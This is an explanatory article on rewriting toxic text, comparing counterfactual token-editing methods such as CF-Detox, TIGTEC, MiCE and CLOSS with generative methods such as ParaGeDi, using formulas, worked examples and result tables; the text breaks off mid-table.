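# Counterfactual and generative methods for rewriting toxic text

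## What does it mean to detoxify a text, and what is a counterfactual?

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic sentence to remove the toxicity while keeping the rest of its meaning. For example, "That idea is dumb and won't work" could become "That idea is flawed and won't work", which drops the rudeness but keeps the verdict. Researchers have developed two main kinds of rewriting method. Counterfactual methods search for a small edit that changes the output of a toxicity classifier, a program that labels texts as toxic or non-toxic. Generative methods use a language model to write the whole sentence anew.

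### What counts as toxic

Toxicity is a loose word for rude, insulting, hateful or threatening language, and what counts as toxic depends on who is judging. Much of the research has relied on Perspective, a free Google service that scores comments. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. (The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, use a much narrower definition that covers only vulgar or profane language and excludes sentences whose message is a deep insult or hatred of a group. Under that definition, "That idea is dumb" probably needs no rewriting.

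In datasets used to train classifiers, raters usually decide by vote whether a text is toxic. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, uses 1.25 million news comments and counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its crowd raters call it toxic. Most comments have four raters, so two votes are usually enough. By that rule, 7.6% of the comments are toxic.

### Rewriting, blocking and cleaning up a model

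Dementieva and colleagues point out that platforms mostly deal with abusive messages by blocking them. Blocking takes only a detector, but it discards whatever else the message contained. Rewriting works only if a message contains something besides contempt, and often it doesn't. Annotators could detoxify 1,103 of the 3,521 toxic German sentences the team collected, and 1,181 of 2,100 Arabic ones. The share was higher for Chinese, 1,000 of 1,380, but the team had already selected Chinese sentences with few toxic words.

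Stopping a language model from producing toxic text is a different task with nearly the same name. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, give models the opening "she should work as a" and train them further so that the continuation is no longer demeaning. This task has no original sentence whose meaning must be preserved. The label alone doesn't show which task a paper is about. For example, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the heading "Text Detoxification" for prompts that ask a model to complete a sentence politely. The tasks sometimes overlap, as in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which describes a pipeline that rewrites the toxic texts in a dataset to try to detoxify the model trained on it.

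### Three aims that pull against each other

A good rewrite is non-toxic, keeps as much of the content as possible and reads fluently. Dementieva and colleagues ask for fluency "on par with the original text", which may not be very fluent itself if it is a social media post.

Each aim is easy to meet alone. Deleting "dumb" from the example leaves "That idea is and won't work", which is inoffensive but ungrammatical. Replacing "dumb" with "stupid" keeps the sentence fluent and faithful, but it is still rude. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses the original sentence as a demonstration for a language model, with the rewrite "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective." This is polite and fluent, but it implies that the idea nearly works, when the speaker said it won't. The prompt calls for a focus on growth and potential rather than criticism, so this loss of meaning is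 deliberate. Other losses are mistakes. In *DetoxLLM* (2024), one model turns a crude demand to delete a page and shut up into a request to remove the page and "turn off the computer".

Deletion is enough when the toxic word carries no content, as with an expletive in the middle of a question. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), annotators were told to change Tatar sentences as little as possible, and they marked each case as a deletion or a rewriting. "Dumb" needs rewriting because it is rude but also expresses the speaker's opinion.

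Adding the three aims into one score hides the conflict. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, a detoxification system that picks among several candidate rewrites, describes an "evasion trap". Let $T$ be toxicity, $S$ the preservation of meaning and $F$ fluency, each between 0 and 1, and score a rewrite by

$$U = 0.55(1-T) + 0.30S + 0.15F,$$

which are the weights that Wang uses for ranking. A pleasant remark about the weather, with $T=0$, $S=0$ and $F=1$, scores 0.70. A faithful rewrite that is still half toxic, with $T=0.5$ and $S=F=0.9$, scores 0.68. The weather wins. Wang therefore throws out every candidate with $S$ below 0.72 or $F$ below 0.70 before ranking the rest. This closes the trap, though somebody still has to choose the thresholds, and with them how much meaning a rewrite may lose.

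### The parts that the methods share

Nearly all detoxification systems use some selection of four components.

A toxicity classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns a label $f(x)$. Usually it computes a probability first, then applies a cut-off to get the label. It is trained on texts that people have labelled, so it picks up their judgements of what is toxic along with any accidental patterns in the data.

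A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs commonly estimate how close two sentences are in meaning with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

A masked language model fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides of each gap. The best-known one is BERT, which learned by predicting a missing word from the rest of the sentence, as *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) explains. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "There is a ___ moment", where a model guided to produce a negative sentence might put "terrible" or "dismal". Without such guidance, the model fills the gap with a likely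 word, which after "That idea is" may well be another insult.

An autoregressive language model writes from left to right. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

For rewriting, the model reads the original sentence and then writes its own version from the beginning. It can therefore change any word, including the ones that were fine, whereas gap-filling leaves every token outside the gaps unchanged.

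### Counterfactuals, from loans to insults

Counterfactuals came into this field from work on explaining automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to tell people why a system had turned them down without describing how the system works internally. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision goes the other way. Producing it requires only a model and a way to find nearby inputs that change the model's output, not a theory of what causes what.

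Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, write the same idea for texts. Given a classifier $f$ and a text $x$, the counterfactual is

$$x_{\mathrm{cf}} = \arg\min_{z}\; c(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x).$$

The counterfactual is the text $z$ with the lowest cost $c(x,z)$ among all texts that $f$ labels differently from $x$. The cost mainly measures how far $z$ is from $x$ in wording or meaning.

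Now let $f$ be a toxicity classifier and $x$ a sentence that it labels toxic. If there are only two labels, a different label must be "non-toxic", so the condition on $f$ achieves the first aim. The cost serves the second, because a text close to $x$ has most likely kept the rest of its meaning. Suppose that $f$ labels "That idea is dumb and won't work" toxic. The version with "stupid" presumably fails the condition. The version with "flawed" passes and changes only one word, so it has the lowest cost of the versions that pass. The version about refinement also passes but replaces half the sentence, and the remark about the weather passes at a still higher cost. This approach is attractive largely because nobody has to supply examples of good rewrites.

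If a classifier has several grades of toxicity, a move from "severely toxic" to "toxic" also changes the label, so the formula has to name a target. Wang and colleagues do this in their survey by requiring $f(z)=y'$ for a chosen label $y'$. The formula also doesn't ensure fluency unless the cost includes it or the program that proposes candidates writes well. Real systems can't check all possible texts, so they search a small part of them and settle for a good candidate. The search is easier with numbers such as income, which Wachter and colleagues used, because a program can adjust numbers gradually but not words. They minimise $\lambda(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$, where $d$ is a distance and $x'$ the altered input, and raise the weight $\lambda$ until the prediction is close enough to the target. Yet the closest earlier work that they cite, by Martens and Provost, dealt with text. It looked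 for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult".

The main weakness of a counterfactual is that it depends on $f$. A change of label shows that $f$ has changed its output, which may have little to do with toxicity. Yue found that the language model Claude Haiku labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labels the same sentence non-toxic when "they" replaces "you". Haiku flags 12% of harmless news comments that contain no "you" and 51% of those that contain four or more, while a single human rater flags 6% and 10%. With Haiku as $f$, the smallest edit that changes the label could be a change of pronoun that leaves an insult in place. Similarly, in an illustration by Bhan and colleagues, the search replaces an expletive with "hell" but also replaces "you" with "they". They call the pronoun change unnecessary and try to undo it with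 a further step.

Small changes that fool a classifier are called adversarial examples, which Wachter and colleagues regard as essentially counterfactuals under another name. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes the two by their effect on people. A counterfactual should ideally change the human judgement along with the model's, whereas an adversarial example changes only the model's. This distinction is sensible, but the formula has no term for human judgement, so we cannot use $f$, the classifier that guides the search, to tell whether an output is detoxified or still toxic in disguise.

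### Other things called counterfactual

Papers on toxicity also use "counterfactual" for texts other than the nearest one across a classifier's boundary. Das and colleagues use it to mean roughly what the model should have written. For each opening that had led to a toxic completion, they prompt a language model for five "positive, non-toxic counterfactual statements", and then train on the results. The statements have to share the opening words but don't otherwise have to be close to the toxic completion, and the prompt sets no condition on a classifier's label.

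Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, use counterfactual sentences to estimate how much a token contributes to toxicity. They mask the token, let a masked language model suggest replacements and record how far the toxicity score falls. In their example, a sentence calling people of some gender stupid scores 0.92. With "smart" or "beautiful" in place of "stupid" the average is 0.05, so "stupid" accounts for 0.87. Replacing the name of the group instead lowers the score by only 0.04. The average of such differences over all the sentences containing a token $t$ is its average treatment effect,

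$$\mathrm{ATE}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{s \ni t}\big[f(s) - \mathbb{E}_{t'} f(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the sentence $s$ with $t'$ in place of $t$, and $f$ now returns a score. The ingredients are those of a counterfactual method, but the product is a table of numbers for training a language model to be less toxic, and no one gets a rewritten sentence. Counterfactual methods do use a related quantity, token importance, which says how much each token contributed to the classifier's verdict on one particular sentence.

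Detoxification aims to change the label a classifier gives a text, whereas fairness research uses counterfactuals to test whether the label stays the same. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) pairs texts that are as alike as possible, except that only one refers to a sensitive attribute such as Islam. If the label changes across many such pairs, that suggests a fault in the classifier.

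### Two families of methods

Bhan and colleagues observed that detoxifiers and counterfactual generators, though developed separately, fall into the same two families. Target-then-replace methods find the tokens responsible for the label and replace them, usually by mask-and-replace, which hides the tokens and uses a masked language model to fill the gaps. Steered text generation uses a language model to write the text and guides it, often with a classifier, toward the desired style or label.

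This division is independent of the distinction between "counterfactual" and "generative". A method can be both counterfactual and generative, or neither, because "counterfactual" describes the conditions the output must meet and "generative" describes how a program produces it.

| | Looks for a counterfactual | Detoxifies without looking for one |
|---|---|---|
| **Target-then-replace** | TIGTEC, CF-Detox | CondBERT, word-list replacement |
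| **Steered text generation** | GYC, CASPer | ParaGeDi |

CF-Detox, the detoxifier of Bhan and colleagues, runs on TIGTEC, a token editor that *TIGTEC* (2023) presents as a tool for explaining classifiers. GYC, from *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020), also aims to change the label, but it steers text generation with a penalty for the wrong label instead of substituting tokens. CASPer similarly steers a text generator. Another approach is to prompt a large language model to edit a text minimally so that its label flips, as one baseline in *iFlip* (2026) does.

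Among detoxification methods, *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) describes CondBERT as masking words that have a high weight in a simple toxicity classifier and replacing them using a masked language model. ParaGeDi steers a paraphrasing model away from toxic wording. The simplest example is in *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026). If a classifier labels a sentence toxic and the dataset has no ready-made rewrite, the algorithm replaces every word that is on a list of toxic words and returns the result. It never runs the classifier again to check whether the label has changed. Bhan and colleagues write that masking detoxifiers and counterfactual editors differ only in how they find the tokens to change. The isiXhosa and Yorùbá algorithm suggests that they can also differ in whether the procedure takes the finished sentence's label into account.

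The families are not sharply separated either. Bhan and colleagues classify Polyjuice, a counterfactual generator built on the autoregressive model GPT-2, as steered generation, while the survey by Wang and colleagues lists it among the methods that first identify words to replace and then fill the gaps.

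## How does a counterfactual method rewrite a toxic sentence?

CF-Detox changes a toxic sentence one token at a time until its toxicity classifier gives a high enough probability that the result is non-toxic. A year earlier, largely the same team had tried its search procedure, TIGTEC, on two other classifiers, one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative and one that distinguishes horror films from comedies by their plot summaries. To adapt TIGTEC for detoxification, Bhan and colleagues used a toxicity classifier, set "non-toxic" as the target label and added a clean-up step.

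The program runs three neural networks. The steering classifier, whose output guides the search, is a BERT model that Bhan and colleagues trained on a separate set of toxic comments. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fills the gaps. A sentence-embedding model estimates how much each rewrite differs in meaning from the original.

### The search, step by step

With the settings that *TIGTEC* recommends, the search works as follows.

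1. Compute every token's importance to the classifier's verdict, and sort the tokens by it.
2. Take the four most important tokens. Mask each of them in turn, leaving the others in place, and have the masked language model list its 50 likeliest fillers for the gap.
3. Put each filler into the gap and run the classifier on the resulting sentence. Compute a cost from the probability of "non-toxic" and the distance in meaning from the original.
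4. For each of the four gaps, keep the four cheapest sentences and discard the other 46.
5. Accept every kept sentence whose probability of being non-toxic passes a threshold. Put the rest in a queue, sorted by cost.
6. If there are too few accepted sentences so far, take the cheapest sentence out of the queue and repeat the procedure on it.

One round therefore tries 200 sentences and keeps 16. Each of the 200 differs from its parent by a single token, so the number of changed tokens grows by at most one per round. If the best-ranked sentence doesn't lead to a successful rewrite, the program can return to one in the queue that ranked slightly lower earlier. The program stops after a set number of attempts, so some sentences get no rewrite.

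A masked language model ranks its entire vocabulary for each gap, so the method limits the fillers to 50 to exclude low-ranked words, which tend to be ungrammatical or out of place. Those words can also make the sentence so unlike ordinary text that the classifier's output becomes unreliable.

CF-Detox can't delete or insert words, because it fills every gap with exactly one token. So it has to replace an expletive with another word, such as the "hell" in the example from Bhan and colleagues, even where a human editor would simply cut it.

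### Which tokens to change first

Bhan and colleagues tried three ways of computing token importance. They differ in how much access they need to the classifier's inner workings and in how long they take.

KernelSHAP needs only the classifier's outputs. It estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the team is the sentence and the winnings are the toxicity score. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the classifier sees only the tokens in a set $S$, with all the others hidden. In a sentence whose set of tokens $N$ has $n$ members, the importance of token $i$ is

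$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the rise in the score when token $i$ joins the tokens in $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over all possible orders of revealing the tokens. A sentence of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so KernelSHAP runs the classifier on a sample of them and fits the values to the results. That still takes many runs, which makes it the slowest of the three methods, but it works with a classifier behind a web service that returns only scores.

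Integrated gradients is cheaper but requires access to the classifier's gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as the numbers representing a token change. The method starts from a neutral input, such as a row of blanks, and moves in a straight line to the real sentence, adding up each token's gradient on the way. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $b_i$ its neutral counterpart, the importance is

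$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(b + a(e-b)\big)\,da .$$

These numbers add up to the difference in score between the sentence and the neutral input, so each token's number is its share of that difference.

Self-attention weights require no extra computation because the classifier calculates them anyway, but reading them requires access to the whole model. BERT puts a special marker at the front of each text, and the classifier bases its prediction on the marker's final embedding. To compute that embedding, every layer mixes in information from the other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes. BERT computes several sets of these weights in parallel, and TIGTEC averages the sets in the last layer. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a token that made the text look toxic from one that made it look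 harmless.

The three methods did about equally well on 500 comments that Bhan and colleagues took from DynaHate, a dataset of hateful comments that are hard to classify automatically. In the table, a rewrite counts as non-toxic if a second toxicity classifier labels it non-toxic, and similarity is the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, as a percentage.

| Importance method | Access to the classifier | Cost | Non-toxic | Similarity | Words kept |
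|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | High | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Lower | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Self-attention | All parameters | None | 87.6% | 87.3% | 88.3% |

The results were just as close on the two other datasets, which contain 951 microaggressions from a blog and 460 posts with social bias. No two methods differ by more than 1.6 percentage points on any of these measures. Integrated gradients leaves the most words unchanged, but its lead over self-attention is 0.4 points on DynaHate, 0.3 on the biased posts and zero on the microaggressions. That is too small to support Bhan and colleagues' argument that it finds the toxic words most accurately. Their advice to use whichever method one's access to the model allows seems sound.

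The agreement between three such different methods might mean that they all find the right words, or that the ranking hardly matters. The comparison on toxic text can't rule out the second explanation because it has no random ranking, but the tests on film reviews include one. According to *TIGTEC*, the search succeeded on 92% of reviews with a random ranking and on about 96% with attention or KernelSHAP. But with the random ranking it changed 9.4% of the words, compared with 4.2% for attention and 4.4% for KernelSHAP. A search that starts with the wrong words usually still succeeds, but it makes unnecessary edits. These averages come from trial runs on only 20 reviews each, though such a large difference in edits is hard to explain by chance.

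TIGTEC can compute the importances once at the start or again in every round. Recomputing makes sense because each edit changes what the remaining words contribute, but with KernelSHAP it would be very slow. On film reviews, TIGTEC succeeded 95.4% of the time with recomputing and 93.6% without, a difference that is not statistically significant. Going from two tokens per round to four helped more, reducing the share of words changed from 6.6% to 4.5%. Going beyond four didn't help further.

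### What makes a candidate cheap

For an original sentence $x$ and a candidate $z$, the cost is

$$\mathrm{cost}(x,z) = -\big(p(\text{non-toxic}\mid z) - \alpha\, d(x,z)\big), \qquad d(x,z) = \frac{1 - s(x,z)}{2}.$$

Here $p$ is the steering classifier's probability that $z$ is non-toxic, and $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings. The distance $d$ runs from 0, when the embeddings point in the same direction, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.3 in both papers.

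The embeddings have to come from a general-purpose model. TIGTEC can also use the classifier's own embedding of a text, but that embedding mostly reflects the classifier's task. *TIGTEC* gives the example of a sentiment classifier, which produces similar embeddings for texts with the same sentiment, whatever they are about. With a toxicity classifier this would be counterproductive, because the distance between the original and the rewrite would grow as the rewrite became less toxic.

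With $\alpha = 0.3$, the cost simplifies to $-p + 0.15(1-s)$. If the similarity $s$ drops from 1 (the same meaning) to 0 (an unrelated one), the cost rises by only 0.15, which a gain of 0.15 in the probability $p$ offsets.

This table uses the example from the previous section. Its probabilities and similarities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Candidate for "That idea is dumb and won't work" | Words changed | $p$ | $s$ | Cost |
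|---|---|---|---|---|
| That idea is stupid and won't work | 1 | 0.08 | 0.98 | −0.077 |
| That idea is silly and won't work | 1 | 0.55 | 0.96 | −0.544 |
| A: That idea is flawed and won't work | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.8925 |
| B: That plan is lovely and will succeed | 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| That idea is great and won't work | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.9275 |

Candidate A is the rewrite we want. Its distance from the original is 0.025, so its penalty is 0.0075 and its cost is −(0.90 − 0.0075) = −0.8925. Candidate B reverses the speaker's opinion. Its distance is 0.2 and its penalty is 0.06, but the classifier gives it a slightly higher probability of being non-toxic, so its cost is −0.90, which is lower than A's. The last candidate has the lowest cost of the three, even though it contradicts itself.

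A larger $\alpha$ would help somewhat. With these numbers, A overtakes B once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.34, but it would overtake "great" only with an $\alpha$ above 1, the top of the range the TIGTEC team searched when tuning the method. If $\alpha$ is too large, staying close to the original counts for so much that "stupid" starts to score well.

The penalty has more influence when the classifier's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they often are with BERT classifiers. If A, B and "great" all had a probability of 0.99, they would differ only in similarity, and A would rank first. So the penalty can decide between candidates that the classifier rates as equally harmless, but it can't make up for even a modest difference in probability.

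### What keeps the meaning in place

CF-Detox would almost certainly never produce B, even though B has the lower cost. B differs from the original in four words, so the search could reach it in the fourth round at the earliest, whereas it finds "flawed" in the first. If the user wants one rewrite, the program stops there and never considers lower-cost sentences further down the tree. The search uses the cost function to choose where to look next and which fillers to keep, but it ends when a candidate passes the threshold, even if the cost could still be reduced.

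The threshold is

$$p(\text{non-toxic}\mid z) \ge \frac{1}{k} + \text{margin},$$

where $k$ is the number of labels. With two labels and the margin of 0.15 that *TIGTEC* recommends, a candidate needs a probability of at least 0.65. "Silly" has 0.55 in the table, so the classifier labels it non-toxic but the program still sends it to the queue. Bhan and colleagues don't state which margin they used for CF-Detox. The choice matters, because a low margin lets the search stop early, with few edits, at a sentence that the classifier can barely tell from a toxic one. A high margin asks for more certainty and usually more edits.

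Changing one token at a time and stopping early leave most of the sentence intact, but they don't ensure that the replacement word stays close in meaning to the original. "Great" and "flawed" are both one edit away and both pass the threshold, and the masked language model may well give "great" the higher probability. Choosing among the accepted sentences at the end can help. In its test on film reviews, TIGTEC generated three counterfactuals and kept the one most similar to the original. In the invented example, that rule would choose "flawed" over "great".

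The program may also make more changes than it needs to. If the offending word ranks fifth in importance, the first round skips it, and the program may accept a sentence with two or three changes when one would have been enough.

### Undoing unnecessary edits

The search does not check whether an early edit is still needed after a later one, which is how the needless change from "you" to "they" got into the example with "hell". Bhan and colleagues look for such edits by checking which changes affected the classifier's output.

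The method applies integrated gradients again, starting from the original toxic sentence instead of the neutral input and ending at the rewrite. Each changed token gets a share of the change in score. Unchanged tokens get zero because their embeddings stay the same along the path. Suppose the probability of "non-toxic" rose from 0.05 to 0.85. If "hell" accounts for 0.78 of that 0.80 increase and "they" for 0.02, changing the pronoun was pointless. The program then repeats the search from the original sentence, using these shares to decide which tokens to target, so it can change the expletive and leave the pronoun alone.

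The second search raised the share of words left unchanged by 4.7 to 4.8% on DynaHate and by less on the other two datasets. If that increase is measured from the roughly 88% in the table above, about a third of the edits on DynaHate were unnecessary, which is a lot for a method promoted for making small edits.

The refinement can only find edits that are unnecessary for changing the classifier's score. If the steering classifier were as sensitive to the word "you" as Claude Haiku was in Yue's experiments, replacing it with "they" might account for much of the change in score. The refinement would then treat that edit as important and keep it.

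### Three other ways to search

TIGTEC is one of several programs that look for textual counterfactuals. Bhan and colleagues tested only TIGTEC, but they suggest that two others, MiCE and CLOSS, could also detoxify text. MiCE and CLOSS both use a classifier to guide their edits to the original text, but they get their replacement words in different ways. Polyjuice, another of these programs, generates text without using a classifier.

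*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced a method that replaces whole stretches of text instead of single tokens. Its editor is T5, a language model that can fill a gap with any number of words. MiCE first masks the 20 to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients, puts the text's label at the front and trains T5 to restore the missing words. This teaches T5 which words go with which label. To make a counterfactual, MiCE masks the important parts of a new text but puts the opposite label in front. It uses a binary search to find a share of tokens, between 0 and 55%, that is just large enough to change the classifier's prediction. At each level of masking it samples 15 versions, and it stops after the first round that produces the target label.

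On full-length film reviews, MiCE changed the label every time and altered 17.3% of the words on average. Ross and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed. Masking random tokens raised the share of words changed to 25.7%, and leaving out the labels in both training and the search raised it to 36.9%. The label still changed in more than 99% of reviews. As with TIGTEC's random ranking, changing the classifier's label is easy, and the hard part is changing few words. Editing a review of around 230 tokens takes about 15 seconds.

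To detoxify a sentence, MiCE could cut an expletive or replace one rude word with a polite phrase, which TIGTEC can't do. The same freedom lets MiCE add content that wasn't in the original, and its search doesn't penalize this.

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, took a more mathematical route with CLOSS. CLOSS doesn't start by trying out words but adjusts their embeddings, which can change gradually. If $E$ holds the embeddings $e_j$ of the original tokens and $y'$ is the target label, it looks for new embeddings $E'$ that minimise

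$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(E'), y'\big) + \sum_j |e'_j - e_j| .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. The second term penalizes every change from the original, so most tokens stay the same. The adjusted embeddings generally don't correspond to real words, so a language model converts them into 30 possible replacements for each position.

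CLOSS then estimates a Shapley value for each replacement, which here measures how much the replacement helps to change the label when combined with others. This can find pairs of edits that work only together, whereas TIGTEC judges one edit at a time. A beam search then combines the most valuable replacements until the label changes, keeping the 15 best partial solutions at each step. Removing the Shapley values raised the failure rate on a BERT classifier of short film reviews from 4.1% to 11.6%, and the share of tokens changed from 2.8% to 5.1%. However, estimating them takes a lot of computation. CLOSS runs the classifier about 540 times per review, and it requires full access to the model.

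Pope and Fern observed two problems with CLOSS that would matter if it were used on insults. It often changes only one or two sentiment words in a review and leaves the rest supporting the old label, so a person would be unlikely to agree that the review's sentiment had changed. It also sometimes turns a sentiment phrase into non-words, possibly because it can't delete the phrase. An insult garbled in this way could get past a toxicity classifier, though most readers would still recognise it.

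Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) uses a GPT-2 model further trained on pairs of sentences, each made up of an original and its counterfactual. The user supplies a sentence and, if they like, a code such as "negation" for the kind of change they want, and the model writes a new sentence. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the classifier has no part in this. A user who wants counterfactuals for a particular classifier has to generate several and keep those that change its prediction. Polyjuice also needs paired sentences to learn from, while TIGTEC can start with any classifier that returns probabilities.

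### A test on film reviews

The TIGTEC team ran all four methods on the same 1,000 film reviews, none longer than 100 words. The task was to change the label given by a sentiment classifier, not a toxicity classifier. They tested two versions of TIGTEC. The first uses attention weights and a masked language model further trained on film reviews. The second uses KernelSHAP and an off-the-shelf masked language model, so it needs only the classifier's outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The perplexity ratio divides the rewrite's perplexity by the original's, so lower values mean more natural text.

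| Method | Success | Similarity | Words changed | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGTEC, full access | 98.2% | 96.8% | 4.2% | 1.25 |
| TIGTEC, outputs only | 92.7% | 96.1% | 4.5% | 1.24 |
| CLOSS | 97.3% | 95.4% | 2.3% | 1.47 |
| MiCE | 99.6% | 81.1% | 18.0% | 1.35 |
| Polyjuice | 60.8% | 55.6% | 72.2% | 1.09 |

*TIGTEC* concludes that its method offers the best compromise, which is fair for this test, but the method's lead over CLOSS is small. TIGTEC succeeded on about nine more reviews out of 1,000, and its rewrites were a little closer in meaning and more natural, but CLOSS changed about half as many words. Part of that difference may come from the stopping rules, since CLOSS stops as soon as the label changes, while TIGTEC keeps editing until it clears its margin. TIGTEC also had an advantage in similarity because its score, like Polyjuice's, is for the closest of three attempts,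 while CLOSS and MiCE had only one.

CLOSS also provides the best evidence on what protects a text's meaning. Its search doesn't measure similarity, yet its rewrites are nearly as close to the originals as TIGTEC's. Both methods replace single tokens and stop early. MiCE also stops early but rewrites longer stretches, and it scores 14 points lower than CLOSS on similarity. The methods differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the cost function, which penalizes changes of meaning only slightly.

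Polyjuice's low success rate is unsurprising because it generates text without using the classifier. McAleese and Keane (2024) independently found a low rate in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*. On 1,000 short sentences from film reviews, Polyjuice changed the label 35% of the time, compared with 96% for a simpler variant of CLOSS and 85 to 88% for GPT-4-Turbo prompted to write counterfactuals. On a second task, classifying whether a passage answers a question, CLOSS reached 99% and GPT-4-Turbo 26 to 42%, depending on the prompt. The language models wrote more natural text in both tasks. GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to what prompting can do today, but a model without access to the classifier's output still has no direct information about where the decision boundary lies.

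These numbers don't transfer directly to toxic text. TIGTEC changed about 4% of the words in a film review, but CF-Detox, which uses the same search, changed about 12% on DynaHate and 29% on the microaggressions. Text length probably explains some of the difference, since one replacement is a much larger share of a ten-word post than of a 60-word review. Removing hostility that runs through a whole sentence may also take more edits than replacing a single negative adjective.

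Similarity is the hardest score to carry over, because a sentiment counterfactual is supposed to reverse the verdict on a film, while a detoxified sentence should keep its original meaning. In one of TIGTEC's examples, "this was a great film in every sense of the word" becomes "this was a dreadful film in every sense of the word", and the rest of the review stays the same. With edits like this one, the method reached an average similarity of almost 97%. The same score would hardly drop if a detoxifier changed "dumb" to "great", even though the sentence would then express the opposite opinion.

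## How does a generative method rewrite a toxic sentence?

A generative method writes the whole sentence anew, so it can delete an expletive, reorder a clause or replace one rude word with three polite ones. CF-Detox can't make any of these changes. However, a generative method may also change harmless words.

A generative model needs guidance on what to change and what to keep. That guidance can come from a second model that adjusts the choice of each token, from training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, or from written instructions to a large language model.

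### Steering a paraphraser

The earliest detoxifiers were trained without parallel data, meaning pairs of toxic sentences and non-toxic rewrites. Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, trained an encoder-decoder, in which one network encodes a sentence and another generates the new version. Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, list the training signals that replaced example rewrites. The model had to reproduce sentences accurately, produce rewrites that a classifier put in the target class, and recover the original when converting a rewrite back. The last condition, called cycle consistency, penalizes lost content because the model can't restore what it has dropped.

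*Civil Rephrases of Toxic Texts with Self-Supervised Transformers* (Laugier et al., 2021) kept cycle consistency but started from T5, a pre-trained language model, and trained it to repair damaged sentences. Pre-training probably helps. When Dale and colleagues tested a system trained only on a small dataset, it scored 0.12 out of 1 for fluency. Their own system, ParaGeDi, which builds on pre-trained models, scored 0.80.

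ParaGeDi splits the work between two models. A paraphraser based on T5 reads the original and gives each possible next token a probability. A GPT-2 model, which never sees the original, estimates how likely the new sentence is to be non-toxic if it continues with that token. The program multiplies the two:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) \;\propto\; P_{\mathrm{para}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\; P_{\mathrm{cc}}(c \mid y_t, y_{<t})^{\,w}.$$

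Here $x$ is the original sentence, $y_{<t}$ the new sentence so far, $y_t$ the candidate token and $c$ the non-toxic class. The weight $w$, which Dale and colleagues set above 1, determines how much the second factor counts. The sign $\propto$ means the program rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

GPT-2 normally predicts text rather than classifying it. Dale and colleagues trained it on comments with a label for "toxic" or "polite" at the front, so it learned which words tend to follow each label. To assess a candidate, the program tries both labels and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the same words. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a class probability:

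$$P_{\mathrm{cc}}(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P_{\mathrm{cc}}(y_{\le t}\mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P_{\mathrm{cc}}(y_{\le t}\mid c')}.$$

Suppose the toxic and non-toxic classes are equally common, and "That idea is dumb" is 19 times as probable after the toxic label as after the non-toxic one. The probability that the sentence is non-toxic is then 1/20, or 0.05.

The next table continues this example with invented numbers. ParaGeDi has written "That idea is", and for simplicity there are only three candidates.

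| Next token | Paraphraser | Non-toxic class | Result, $w=1$ | Result, $w=2$ | Result, $w=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dumb | 0.70 | 0.05 | 11.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
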